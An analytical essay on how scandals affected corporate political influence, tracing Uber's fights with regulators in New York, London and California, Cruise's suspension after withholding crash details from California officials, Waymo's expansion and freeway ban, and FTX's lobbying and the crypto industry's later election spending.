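- **Pay.** In July 2018 the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich reported to the city's taxi regulator that 85% of app drivers earned less than $17.22 an hour after expenses, the equivalent of a $15 minimum wage for an employee.
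- **Suicides.** Six professional drivers had killed themselves in recent months, three of them taxi drivers. Financial distress was among the reasons, and campaigners connected it with the growth of ride-hailing.

The politics had changed too. De Blasio won his second and last term in November 2017, so Uber's users could no longer vote him out. The council also had a new speaker, Corey Johnson, who supported the bill. New York was tightening its rules on Airbnb, the home-rental company, as well, even though Airbnb had not had a year of controversy like Uber's. Karen Hinton, de Blasio's press secretary in 2015, thought people hadn't known enough about the subject the first time.

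Users also had less to fear from the cap, because it left every existing car on the road and by 2018 most people could find one easily. Arun Sundararajan, a New York University professor who has studied Uber, said the cap would matter less to the companies because they had already flooded the market. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that it could even protect Uber from new competitors. Uber may have fought less hard partly because it had less to lose.

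Lyft is the obvious company to compare with Uber because it had similar interests and no comparable scandal. It also opposed the cap and lost, which suggests the council was mainly worried about traffic and pay. But the cap applied to the whole industry, so Lyft may have lost because of Uber's reputation, and its defeat doesn't show whether it could have stopped a cap by itself.

The size of the majority also makes the scandals look less important. The council has 51 members, so 14 of the 39 who voted yes would have had to change sides to defeat the bill. Without the scandals, Uber might have been popular enough to pressure the city into dropping the cap before any vote, as it did in 2015, but the cap would probably still have passed.

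The controversies most clearly affected what Uber was willing to do. Khosrowshahi was trying to show that the company had grown up, and Sundararajan thought that another "de Blasio view" would have undermined that. Bradley Tusk, who had helped to run the 2015 campaign, said that a "bare-knuckle fight" was no longer in Uber's DNA. Tusk had an interest in praising the old methods, and resentment of them may have lost Uber more votes than repeating them would have won. Even so, a company apologising for its past behaviour can't easily use the same tactics again.

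### London refuses a licence

Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, licenses minicab companies and had the power to close Uber's business there. By law, it must grant a licence to any applicant that it considers a "fit and proper person" and that meets the other requirements. Unlike New York's council, which had to decide how many cars the city needed, TfL had to decide whether it could trust Uber.

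Uber received a five-year licence in 2012, when it was very small. When it applied to renew in February 2017, Transport for London (TfL) was already investigating it and so granted only four months. On 22 September 2017, TfL refused to renew the licence. *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court* (Burnett and Supperstone, 2019), a later High Court judgment, lists TfL's complaints that Uber had misled it in 2014 about how the app took bookings, had Greyball software available, and had shown a lack of corporate responsibility on public safety. The safety complaints included how Uber reported possible crimes to the police and how its drivers obtained medical certificates and background checks.

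Greyball was one of TfL's main reasons, but sexual harassment at Uber's headquarters was not. According to Tom Elvidge, Uber's British manager, TfL did not dispute that nobody had misused Greyball in Britain (*First Witness Statement of Thomas Elvidge*, 2018). He accepted that the company should have been more open when TfL asked about it. So the scandal that spread from other countries to London was the one about deceiving regulators, which gave TfL a reason to doubt what Uber told it.

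At first Uber responded much as it had in New York. Elvidge said the mayor and TfL had "caved in" to people who wanted to restrict consumer choice, Reuters' *'Unfit' Uber stripped of London license, CEO tweets 'pls work w/us'* reported, and Uber started a petition that gathered almost a million signatures. Khosrowshahi, less than a month into the job, took a different line in a message to staff. "The truth is that there is a high cost to a bad reputation," he wrote, according to City AM's *How Uber's CEO responded to losing its London license*. He did not think Uber had done everything it was accused of in London, but he told staff that what people thought of the company really mattered, and that its actions in one part of the world could have serious consequences in another.

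That is unusually direct evidence of how an executive saw the problem, though Khosrowshahi had good reason to emphasise it, because the bad reputation came from his predecessor's time and he was trying to persuade staff to change. In the same message, he promised that Uber would appeal against TfL's decision "vigorously".

The petition did not help. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, replied that TfL had made its decision independently (Mayor of London, *Mayor responds to Uber petition*, 2017). At the appeal in June 2018, the judge, Emma Arbuthnot, criticised Uber because it had "tried to whip up public outcry" (HuffPost UK, *Uber 'On Probation' After Winning 15-Month Licence In London*). By then Uber had told the court that it regretted the campaign. Support from a million users can put pressure on a mayor who wants to be re-elected, but it does little to persuade a judge that a company is trustworthy.

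### What Uber conceded

Uber gave up its objections in stages. In January 2018 it still disputed some of TfL's complaints. In February Elvidge accepted several of them and rejected others. By June the company's lawyers were telling the court that it "fully accepts that the Decision was justified" and asking for a licence of only 18 months, a request they later cut to 15.

Uber had also appointed three independent directors to its London business, one of them as chair, and replaced the executive in charge. It introduced a new policy on reporting alleged crimes to the police, and it required drivers to take a break after ten hours of work (Fortune, 2018). The most unusual concession was an agreement with the American parent company that let the London board raise concerns with TfL without first asking anyone else at Uber. This dealt with the worry that the London company might not know, or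 might not be free to say, what the rest of Uber was doing.

Arbuthnot granted a 15-month licence. TfL and Uber had agreed a list of conditions before the hearing, so Uber still had some say over the wording, but it had little room to refuse. Transport for London's *Uber London Limited licensing decision* (2019) lists four of the conditions:

- Uber had to produce an independently verified report on its systems every six months.
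- It had to have three non-executive directors on its board.
- It had to give TfL at least 28 days' notice before changing the way it operated.
- It had to maintain arrangements with the police for reporting complaints that might be criminal.

These conditions let TfL rely less on Uber's word. A licensing authority can make a company it distrusts pay for checks, then use the results to decide whether to renew its licence, whereas a legislator can only discount what the company says or look for another expert.

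### The second refusal and the later licences

Transport for London (TfL) refused Uber a licence again in November 2019, for different reasons. TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) acknowledges that Uber had been transparent and productive in its dealings with TfL. But a flaw in the app had let unauthorised drivers put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and pick up passengers on at least 14,000 trips. TfL no longer had the same complaint about Uber's honesty, but it did not trust Uber's systems to prevent similar failures.

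The evidence at Uber's second appeal (Westminster Magistrates' Court, 2020) shows how much checking TfL now wanted. TfL had commissioned the consultancy Cognizant to examine how Uber managed changes to its software, and Cognizant found the process below standard. Uber made improvements and hired KPMG, which reported that the changes were working. TfL then hired PA Consulting to review KPMG's report. Uber's breaches of the rules fell from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 4 in the second quarter of 2020.

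The judge, Tanweer Ikram, found that Uber had mishandled the photo fraud and given TfL the wrong impression that it had fixed the problem. But he attributed this to "misplaced optimism rather than an attempt to mislead". This helped Uber a great deal, because he said a finding of bad faith would have been a serious matter. He granted an 18-month licence with agreed conditions and ordered Uber to pay TfL's costs of £374,770.

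| Date | Decision | Length of licence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | TfL grants a licence | 5 years |
| May 2017 | TfL grants a licence while it investigates | 4 months |
| September 2017 | TfL refuses | None |
| June 2018 | Court grants a licence with conditions | 15 months |
| September 2019 | TfL grants a licence with added conditions | 2 months |
| November 2019 | TfL refuses | None |
| September 2020 | Court grants a licence with conditions | 18 months |
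| March 2022 | TfL grants a licence | 30 months |
| September 2024 | TfL grants a licence with conditions | 30 months |

The 2022 licence, reported in Engadget's *Uber secures 30-month London taxi license* (2022), was the first long licence TfL had granted without a court's involvement since the dispute began. The current licence runs until March 2027, according to the Institute of Licensing's *Uber granted fresh operating licence by Transport for London 'with conditions'* (2024), and is still only half as long as the one Uber got in 2012.

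Uber never had to stop operating in London when Transport for London refused to renew its licence, because the law let it continue during each appeal. The refusals therefore harmed Uber much less than they might have, and it had almost a year each time to fix the problems the regulator had found. Without that rule, Uber might have conceded faster, or London's passengers might have put much more pressure on the mayor.

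### Proposition 22

California gives the strongest evidence against any lasting loss of influence. In 2019 its legislature passed AB 5, a law that would have made many ride-hailing and delivery drivers employees. Uber had lobbied for an exemption but failed to get one. It then worked with Lyft, DoorDash and other companies to write Proposition 22, a ballot measure that kept drivers self-employed but promised them minimum earnings and some help with health insurance.

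The companies spent about $200 million, a record for a California ballot measure at the time. Their opponents, mainly unions, spent roughly a tenth as much. In August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees while the dispute continued. Both threatened to shut down in the state, but an appeal court suspended the order. In November voters approved the measure with about 59% of the vote.

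Opponents challenged Proposition 22 in court. A judge ruled in August 2021 that it violated the state constitution, an appeal court restored most of it in March 2023, and California's Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in July 2024. In 2020, three years after its worst scandals, Uber had helped write the law and get it passed, overriding a legislature it had failed to persuade.

Money was important, but it can't fully explain why the companies lost Austin's referendum and won Proposition 22. They spent more than $90 per vote cast in Austin, where about 88,000 people voted, and about $12 in California, where about 17 million did. The comparison is rough because television advertising costs less per person in a big state. The questions also differed. Austin's voters had to weigh the companies' convenience against passengers' safety, while Californians heard that a no vote could mean higher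 fares and less work for drivers. The pandemic had also made many people more dependent on deliveries. Proposition 22 was mainly about employment, so it shows that Uber could still win a political fight but is weaker evidence of whether people trusted it on safety.

### Ballot campaigns and sexual-assault cases, 2025 and 2026

Uber's next controversy concerned passenger safety. In August 2025 the New York Times reported that Uber had received a complaint of sexual assault or sexual misconduct in the United States about every eight minutes, on average, between 2017 and 2022. Uber said that most complaints were about less serious behaviour, such as unwanted comments, and that 99.9% of trips ended without any incident.

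Two months later Uber got much of what it wanted from California's legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that came out of a deal with Uber, Lyft and the Service Employees International Union. One allowed about 800,000 drivers to form a union while remaining self-employed. The other greatly reduced the insurance the companies had to carry for crashes caused by uninsured or underinsured drivers. The union had been one of Uber's main opponents over Proposition 22, but it could support the deal without trusting Uber because it gained the right to organise the drivers.

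In 2026 Uber proposed another ballot measure, this time to limit what lawyers could take from their clients' compensation after any car crash in California. The state's trial lawyers responded with a measure that would have put ride-hailing companies in the same legal category as taxis, buses and trains, with a higher duty to protect passengers, according to KPBS's *Rideshare liability measure qualifies for November ballot* (2026). The lawyers' measure also included new safety requirements to prevent sexual misconduct, MyNewsLA's *Rideshare Liability Measure Qualifies for State Ballot* (2026) reports. Each side had raised or set aside more than $75 million.

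Neither measure reached the voters. On 25 June Newsom signed Senate Bill 623, a compromise between Uber and the lawyers. The law lets Uber reduce its liability in crashes but sets new rules for how it checks drivers' backgrounds, according to CalMatters' *Newsom signs law that lets Uber, attorneys avoid ballot measure fight* (2026). Uber could negotiate because it had the money for a long campaign, and state leaders wanted to avoid one. Its bad reputation was also less of a disadvantage because voters disliked its opponents too. The New York Sun's *Ambulance Chasing Lawyers Seek More Money From Rideshare Companies in California* describes how Uber presented its measure as protection from predatory "billboard lawyers".

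Uber did less well in court. In February 2026 a federal jury in Phoenix ordered it to pay $8.5 million to a woman who said her driver had raped her. Consumer Notice, which offers case reviews to potential claimants, reported in *Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit Reaches Settlement Ahead of Trial* (2026) that passengers had won the last two federal trials by October. Uber settled the next case just before opening statements.

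Proposition 22 had the wording Uber wanted, but it did not always protect the company either. In September 2026 an arbitrator ordered Uber to pay $40 million to the parents of a woman who died on a freeway in 2023 after her driver left her there. CalMatters' *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway* (2026) reports that Uber relied partly on the measure and that the arbitrator rejected its arguments.

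### What Uber lost and what restored it

Uber kept its access to officials throughout. Khosrowshahi met politicians in New York before they voted for the cap, and TfL's commissioner met him while TfL was defending its refusal. Those meetings gave Uber a chance to learn what officials wanted, but they did not restore the power to block rules that Uber had shown in 2015.

London is the clearest example of a loss caused by misconduct, because TfL gave the misconduct as its reason. The dispute lasted four and a half years, from the first refusal in September 2017 to the 30-month licence of March 2022. New management and concessions did most to end it. Khosrowshahi and the new directors could admit to mistakes other people had made, and TfL could check whether they had fixed them. The second refusal prolonged the dispute by more than two years, and the photo fraud that led to it happened mostly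 after Khosrowshahi took over.

The same new management achieved little in New York. Uber could offer TfL better reports and a stronger board, but New York's council wanted fewer new cars, and Uber could satisfy it only by accepting the cap. An apology helps only if officials object mainly to the company's behaviour.

In California, Uber regained influence without first resolving doubts about whether it could be trusted. It relied on money and on people who did not want to lose the service, which was possible because Californians can pass laws by ballot measure. Uber could not bypass TfL this way in London, and in Austin it had lost the vote.

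By 2026 Uber was also more willing to compromise. Ten years earlier it had left Austin rather than accept the city's fingerprint checks. In California it agreed to new rules on background checks in return for lower liability for crashes.

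## Cruise, Waymo and the rules for driverless taxis

Cruise and Waymo both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023, with similar technology and the same regulators. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, and Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. That October, a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a street, and California officials accused the company of failing to tell them about the dragging. The officials took Cruise's driverless cars off the road but let Waymo keep operating. Few scandals allow such a close comparison between a company and its rival, although Cruise was already in more trouble than Waymo before the crash.

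### Who licenses driverless taxis

To run a driverless taxi service in California, a company needs permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars are safe enough for public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them. According to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), a company suspended by the DMV also loses its right to carry passengers in driverless cars, and the CPUC can keep its own ban in place after the DMV lifts the suspension. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, investigates defects and oversees recalls but does not license taxis. San Francisco had no power to refuse Cruise or Waymo a permit, unlike London, which had refused one to Uber.

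In early 2023 Cruise could charge for driverless rides only at night and in part of San Francisco, while Waymo could charge only if a safety driver was in the car. On 10 August the CPUC voted 3–1 to let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. City officials had objected because both companies' cars had blocked streets and got in the way of fire crews. On 18 August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise, but not Waymo, to halve its fleet.

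### The crash

The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM commissioned and Cruise filed with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). At about 9:30pm on 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before it stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car was supposed to pull out of traffic after a side collision, so it drove on for about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph, with the woman underneath.

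The police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault. Cruise was responsible for its car's second movement, which the DMV said may have injured the woman further.

The first news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives spent the night trying to correct this, using a short video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the Cruise car dragged her. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45am, and the company's leaders discussed it at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45. By the time Cruise first briefed officials that morning, more than 100 employees had been told. Cruise kept showing journalists the short video into the afternoon.

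### What Cruise told officials

Cruise planned to play officials a full 45-second video and answer their questions, letting "the video speak for itself". A poor internet connection disrupted most of these meetings, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging.

| Officials | What happened on 3 October | When they got or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video with connection problems; Cruise did not mention the dragging | Same day |
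| DMV and highway patrol | Video with connection problems; Cruise did not mention the dragging | 13 October |
| CPUC | Phone call in which Cruise did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Video played clearly several times; officials noticed the second movement and asked about it | Same day |

The accounts conflict on two points. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says the video ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned of the second movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, but could not establish which version the DMV saw. In a sworn declaration filed by the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), a CPUC analyst stated that Cruise never offered a video during their call. Cruise's employee said he did offer one, and internal messages written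 before the dispute support him.

Nobody disputes that Cruise didn't tell officials what was in the video. This was the more serious failing, because a bad connection can explain why officials missed part of the video but not why nobody told them about it.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them. The best evidence against deliberate deception is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours. But there was also second-hand evidence that an employee was relieved the DMV had missed the dragging. The firm, whose clients were Cruise and GM, interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's.

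Intent made no difference to the CPUC. Its rules forbid companies to mislead it, even by accident, and leaving out an essential fact counts.

### The crash or the silence

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Either ground alone was legally sufficient. To get the permits back, Cruise had to answer eight questions. Most were about the car's behaviour and safety procedures, and only two were directly about the company's failure to share the full data. So the DMV would probably have taken some action even if Cruise had been completely honest.

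The timing suggests that the silence made the penalty harsher. The DMV had the full video for 11 days before it acted. On 16 October, a meeting about other business turned into an argument over whether Cruise had misled the DMV, and a highway patrol official later told the company that his side felt "punked". A week later, a political consultant relayed word from the governor's office that the DMV was considering revoking the permit because it did not believe Cruise had shown it the full video. NHTSA, which had received the video on the first day, opened an investigation on 16 October but did not order the cars off the road.

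Officials may also have delayed because they needed time to understand the defect, since at that same meeting they were still asking why the car had moved. And most of what is known about the DMV's anger comes from Cruise's own staff.

Cruise still had access to the people making the decision. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, spoke to the DMV's director and asked for another way to resolve the matter, but the DMV announced the suspension the same morning. The company's vice president for government affairs had already written to colleagues that regulators "rely on us a lot more than we anticipate". Cruise's own cameras had recorded the crash, so the DMV depended on the company for much of the evidence. Technical knowledge usually gives a company influence, but here it made the omission look worse.

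### Fines, departures and closure

Cruise paused its driverless service in every city and recalled all 950 of its vehicles. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Vogt and his co-founder Daniel Kan resigned in November 2023 and that the company laid off about 900 people, a quarter of its staff, the next month. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators also left. Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

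The fines were much smaller:

- **CPUC, June 2024:** $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000.
- **NHTSA, September 2024:** $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging.
- **Justice Department, November 2024:** $500,000. Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report in order to influence its investigation.

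All three penalties were for what Cruise told officials or failed to tell them, not for the injury. Cruise's admission to the Justice Department is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's milder conclusion ten months earlier.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on the company since 2016. GM said that expanding the service would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. It did not list the scandal as a reason, but the scandal had made both problems worse, because Cruise had carried no passengers in driverless cars for more than a year while Waymo was expanding. A company less willing to accept losses might have closed Cruise even without the scandal. Losing the permits did far more damage than the fines of about $2.1 million.

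### Whether the damage reached Waymo

KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* noted that the suspension applied only to Cruise. But the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated the city's request that the CPUC reverse its August decision, and a reversal would have affected Waymo too.

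The CPUC did not reverse it. In March 2024, just over four months after the suspension, it let Waymo expand into Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco, despite objections from local officials. According to Waymo's application to the CPUC, the DMV approved a much larger area in November 2025. The CPUC approved it on 14 August 2026. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the area includes Sacramento and southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border.

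Waymo won these approvals despite safety problems. NHTSA began investigating in 2025 after Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses, and Waymo issued a recall that December. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said it had contacted NHTSA the same day, and it published an account of the crash. NHTSA still opened an investigation, which did not stop Waymo from expanding.

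Waymo kept its influence over legislation too. In early 2024 Dave Cortese, a California state senator, proposed giving cities power to regulate driverless taxis. The industry opposed the bill, and Cortese withdrew it that summer. Even in the year after Cruise's suspension, the cities that had been the industry's main critics did not gain this power. In February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer argued for national rules on driverless cars at a US Senate committee hearing, where senators also questioned him about the school buses and the injured child.

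This suggests that the regulators could distinguish between the two companies. That was easier for them than for a legislature, because a permit covers one company, while a law like New York's cap on ride-hailing cars applies to both Uber and Lyft. The regulators also had reasons to favour Waymo that were unrelated to honesty. Before the crash, they had asked only Cruise to cut its fleet, and Waymo's cars had a better record on the road.

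### New rules for every operator

California did not tighten its rules for all operators until April 2026. California State Assembly (2026) described the changes as the DMV's most significant update since it first permitted driverless testing in 2018. They require more data about how the cars perform and give the DMV new ways to enforce its rules. According to Particle News' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks*, police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must report it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 in serious cases. Companies must also answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds and clear their cars from an area within two minutes of an order to do so.

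Cruise's conduct probably added to the pressure for these rules, but there is little evidence that it caused them. The requirements on emergency crews address complaints that San Francisco's firefighters had made about both companies before the crash. The police notices come from a 2024 state law that dealt with a different problem, the lack of a driver to ticket. The DMV had also begun consulting on driverless trucks early in 2023, and the new rules opened the state to them. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes this as a milestone for trucking companies, so the industry also gained from the package.

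The CPUC had also been considering broader reporting requirements before the crash, and it adopted new ones in late 2024. The only reporting duty that clearly resulted from the scandal applied to Cruise alone, which agreed in its settlement to send extra collision reports to the CPUC and NHTSA.

In June 2025, NHTSA loosened federal crash-reporting rules despite Cruise's earlier omissions. It gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes and stopped requiring reports of some minor ones. The Trump administration wanted to reduce the burden on driverless-car companies.

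### Waymo's freeway ban

In spring 2026 Waymo's cars began driving into closed freeway construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted 13 incidents in federal records, six in Phoenix and seven around San Francisco. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA. It then updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

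The repair did not work well enough. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, although the order covered only California. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports two further recalls later that month.

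Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets, whereas Cruise had lost its whole driverless service in the state. The two defects called for different remedies. Waymo's was mainly a problem on freeways, and the company said nobody was hurt in the 5 November incident. Cruise's software could have dragged someone after a collision on any street. Waymo's openness may also explain some of the lighter penalty, since the DMV's stated reasons in November did not include misleading officials.

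The ban also shows that candour does little to help a company whose repairs fail. Waymo was banned even though it had recalled its cars and told NHTSA what was wrong with them. Its own figures, which Potter quotes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, showed 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. Uber's openness had not saved its London licence in 2019 either. Candour probably matters most after a first failure, when a regulator has to decide whether to believe the company's explanation and give it time to fix the problem. If the same failure happens again, the regulator can judge the repair without relying on the company's account.

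## FTX and the crypto industry's recovery in Washington

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, where customers bought, sold and stored digital tokens. Investors once valued it at $32 billion, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, became the industry's best-known advocate in Washington. The company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after passing billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. FTX never regained influence, but the rest of the industry won its first major federal law in July 2025, less than three years after the bankruptcy.

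### Bankman-Fried's access to officials

Bankman-Fried gave about $40 million to campaigns and political groups for the 2022 midterms, mostly to help Democrats, according to Roll Call's *As FTX burned, lawmakers said to be dithering over regulator*. Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, gave more than $20 million to help Republicans. In the year before FTX's bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried testified before at least three congressional committees.

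Bankman-Fried had extensive contact with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator that had fined the stablecoin issuer Tether in 2021. In *SBF is about to be grilled by Congress*, Schwartz (2022) reported that the commission's chair, Rostin Behnam, met him ten times about an application from FTX. The company wanted to let customers trade derivatives with borrowed money without going through a broker. Its software would sell their positions automatically if their losses grew too large. Bankman-Fried said he had spent "tens of thousands" of hours with the commission, presumably counting his staff's time, since even 10,000 hours is more than a year of round-the-clock work.

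Bankman-Fried had exceptional access, including ten meetings, but the commission still had not decided on the application when FTX collapsed and the company withdrew it.

### The Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act

American law left a gap in the oversight of crypto exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, such as company shares. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives based on commodities, but it can do little except pursue fraud and manipulation in the market for the commodities themselves. Both agencies treated bitcoin as a commodity, so neither could set rules for an exchange that simply sold it.

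Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Agriculture Committee, introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act (DCCPA) in August 2022 to give that power to the CFTC. The bill would have required exchanges to register, keep customers' money separate from their own and limit conflicts of interest. Fees on the industry would have paid for the extra supervision.

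The rule on customers' money dealt with what went wrong at FTX, but most of the missing money was in the company's Bahamas exchange, which officially did not serve Americans. Georgia Quinn, general counsel of the crypto bank Anchorage Digital, told Roll Call that basic regulation could still have warned officials, at least through FTX's American branch.

Other crypto companies disliked the bill well before the collapse. Kristin Smith, who ran the Blockchain Association, a trade group, called it "the SBF bill" and said its wording "very much favored the FTX business model". FTX already owned a CFTC-licensed exchange, so it would probably have found the new rules easier to follow than most of its rivals would.

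Bankman-Fried's proposed rules, published in October 2022, annoyed many people in the industry. The strongest objections came from decentralised finance, where software replaces the exchange. A duty to register and keep records makes sense for FTX, but a programmer who has published code may have no way to identify its users. *Sam Bankman-Fried was the face of crypto in D.C* (Schwartz, 2022) quotes Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the Tezos network, who said the proposals would have imposed rules on developers "that they cannot meaningfully comply with".

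It is harder to say how much of the bill's text FTX shaped. Smith called Bankman-Fried the "driving force" behind the bill, but she said so after his disgrace, when her members had good reason to blame him for a bill they opposed. Boozman said the sponsors had consulted the whole industry. The senators also had their own reason to back the bill, because their committee oversees the CFTC and would have gained authority along with it.

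### What happened to the bill and the donations

Brett Quick of the Crypto Council for Innovation, another trade group, told Schwartz that the DCCPA had more momentum than any other crypto bill, though passing it by the end of 2022 "was always going to be a heavy lift". After FTX collapsed, Stabenow and Boozman promised to revise the bill, but their committee never voted on it, and it expired in January 2023.

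A similar House bill, which Schwartz described as "untainted by Bankman-Fried", did better. Its Republican sponsor, Glenn Thompson, took much the same approach in a broader 2023 bill, which also made the CFTC the main regulator for many tokens and passed the House in May 2024. This suggests that the tie to FTX damaged the DCCPA, though Republicans had also taken control of the House by then, which made Thompson a committee chair.

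FTX's collapse made some critics of the crypto industry more eager for legislation. In May 2022 Sherrod Brown, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had said that lobbyists made it impossible to pass anything that would protect the public. After FTX went bankrupt, he called for comprehensive regulation.

Politicians hurried to get rid of FTX's money. The news site CoinDesk found that 196 members of the new Congress, more than a third, had received donations from FTX executives. Many gave the same amount to charity. FTX's new managers, who were trying to repay customers, asked for the money back and warned that a gift to charity did not cancel the debt. In McDonnell and Werner's boycott study, refunds were a sign of embarrassment, but in FTX's case politicians also faced a possible lawsuit.

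Prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried had used illegal donations "to try to purchase influence over cryptocurrency regulation", according to Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* (2024). They later dropped the campaign-finance charge because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him for it.

### Enforcement against other exchanges

Quinn told Roll Call, "We've lost credibility as an industry as a whole." In June 2023 the SEC sued Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, and then Coinbase, the largest in the United States, on consecutive days. In November it sued Kraken, another American exchange. Binance pleaded guilty that month to breaking anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. The consultancy Cornerstone Research counted 46 SEC crypto cases in 2023, up from 30 in 2022.

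Coinbase is the most useful comparison with FTX. The SEC accused it of running an exchange and other services without registering, not of stealing or losing anyone's money. Coinbase could therefore argue that it was being punished for a rival's crimes, although the SEC had begun investigating it before FTX failed, and the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, had been saying since 2021 that most tokens were securities. FTX's fraud probably made the SEC act faster and gave it more political support, but the SEC would have brought some of these cases anyway.

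Judges soon limited what the SEC could do. In July 2023 a federal judge ruled that Ripple, a payments company, had not broken securities law when it sold its token to the public through exchanges, but had broken it in direct sales to institutions. The next month an appeals court found that the SEC had no good reason to reject a fund that held bitcoin when it had approved funds based on bitcoin futures. The SEC allowed the first funds holding bitcoin in January 2024, which brought large investment firms such as BlackRock into the market. In March, however, another judge let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase continue.

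Crypto prices also recovered, with Bitcoin rising from about $16,000 in November 2022 to more than $73,000 in March 2024. As a result, the companies had more money for politics, and politicians heard from fewer angry investors. But higher prices did not give the industry much platform power. In the Federal Reserve's annual household survey, the share of American adults who held or used cryptocurrency fell from 12% in 2021 to 7% in 2023.

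### Fairshake and the 2024 elections

In 2023 the industry set up Fairshake, a super PAC, with one affiliate to support Republicans and another to support Democrats. Most of its money came from Coinbase, Ripple and partners at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The SEC was suing both Coinbase and Ripple, so they had much to gain from a friendlier government.

Fairshake's advertisements typically do not mention cryptocurrency, according to Citation Needed's *FairShake*, a profile by the technology writer Molly White. An advertisement about jobs or character can hurt a candidate without drawing attention to crypto or reminding voters of FTX. Few voters cared much about crypto rules, so the industry could keep the issue in quiet politics while making sure that every candidate knew who had paid for the advertisements.

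Citation Needed's *Follow the crypto 2024* (2024) lists the largest targets of crypto super PAC spending. The PACs spent about $40 million to help Bernie Moreno, the Republican who defeated Brown in Ohio, and $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost California's Senate primary. They also spent about $10 million each supporting Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, both Democrats who won. White reported that Fairshake also spent $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, a New York congressman who lost his primary.

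Published totals for 2024 differ by more than $100 million. The best figure for what the network spent on elections is $133 million. It comes from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), whose *PAC Table 3a* (2025) shows $57.8 million from the Republican affiliate, $40.7 million from Fairshake itself and $34.5 million from the Democratic affiliate. These sums cover only spending for or against candidates, so they leave out transfers within the network. Other totals measure different things:

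- **$119 million** is what crypto companies had given to political groups by August 2024, according to Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending*.
- **$169 million** is what Fairshake said it had raised by that month. Axios' *Crypto is dominating corporate election spending* (2024) explains that a higher figure, $202 million, counts some gifts of cryptocurrency twice.
- **$260 million** is everything Fairshake reported receiving in 2023 and 2024. This figure probably includes the same double counting. It also includes $23 million in bitcoin that Coinbase gave in December 2024, after the elections, and $64 million of the total was still unspent.
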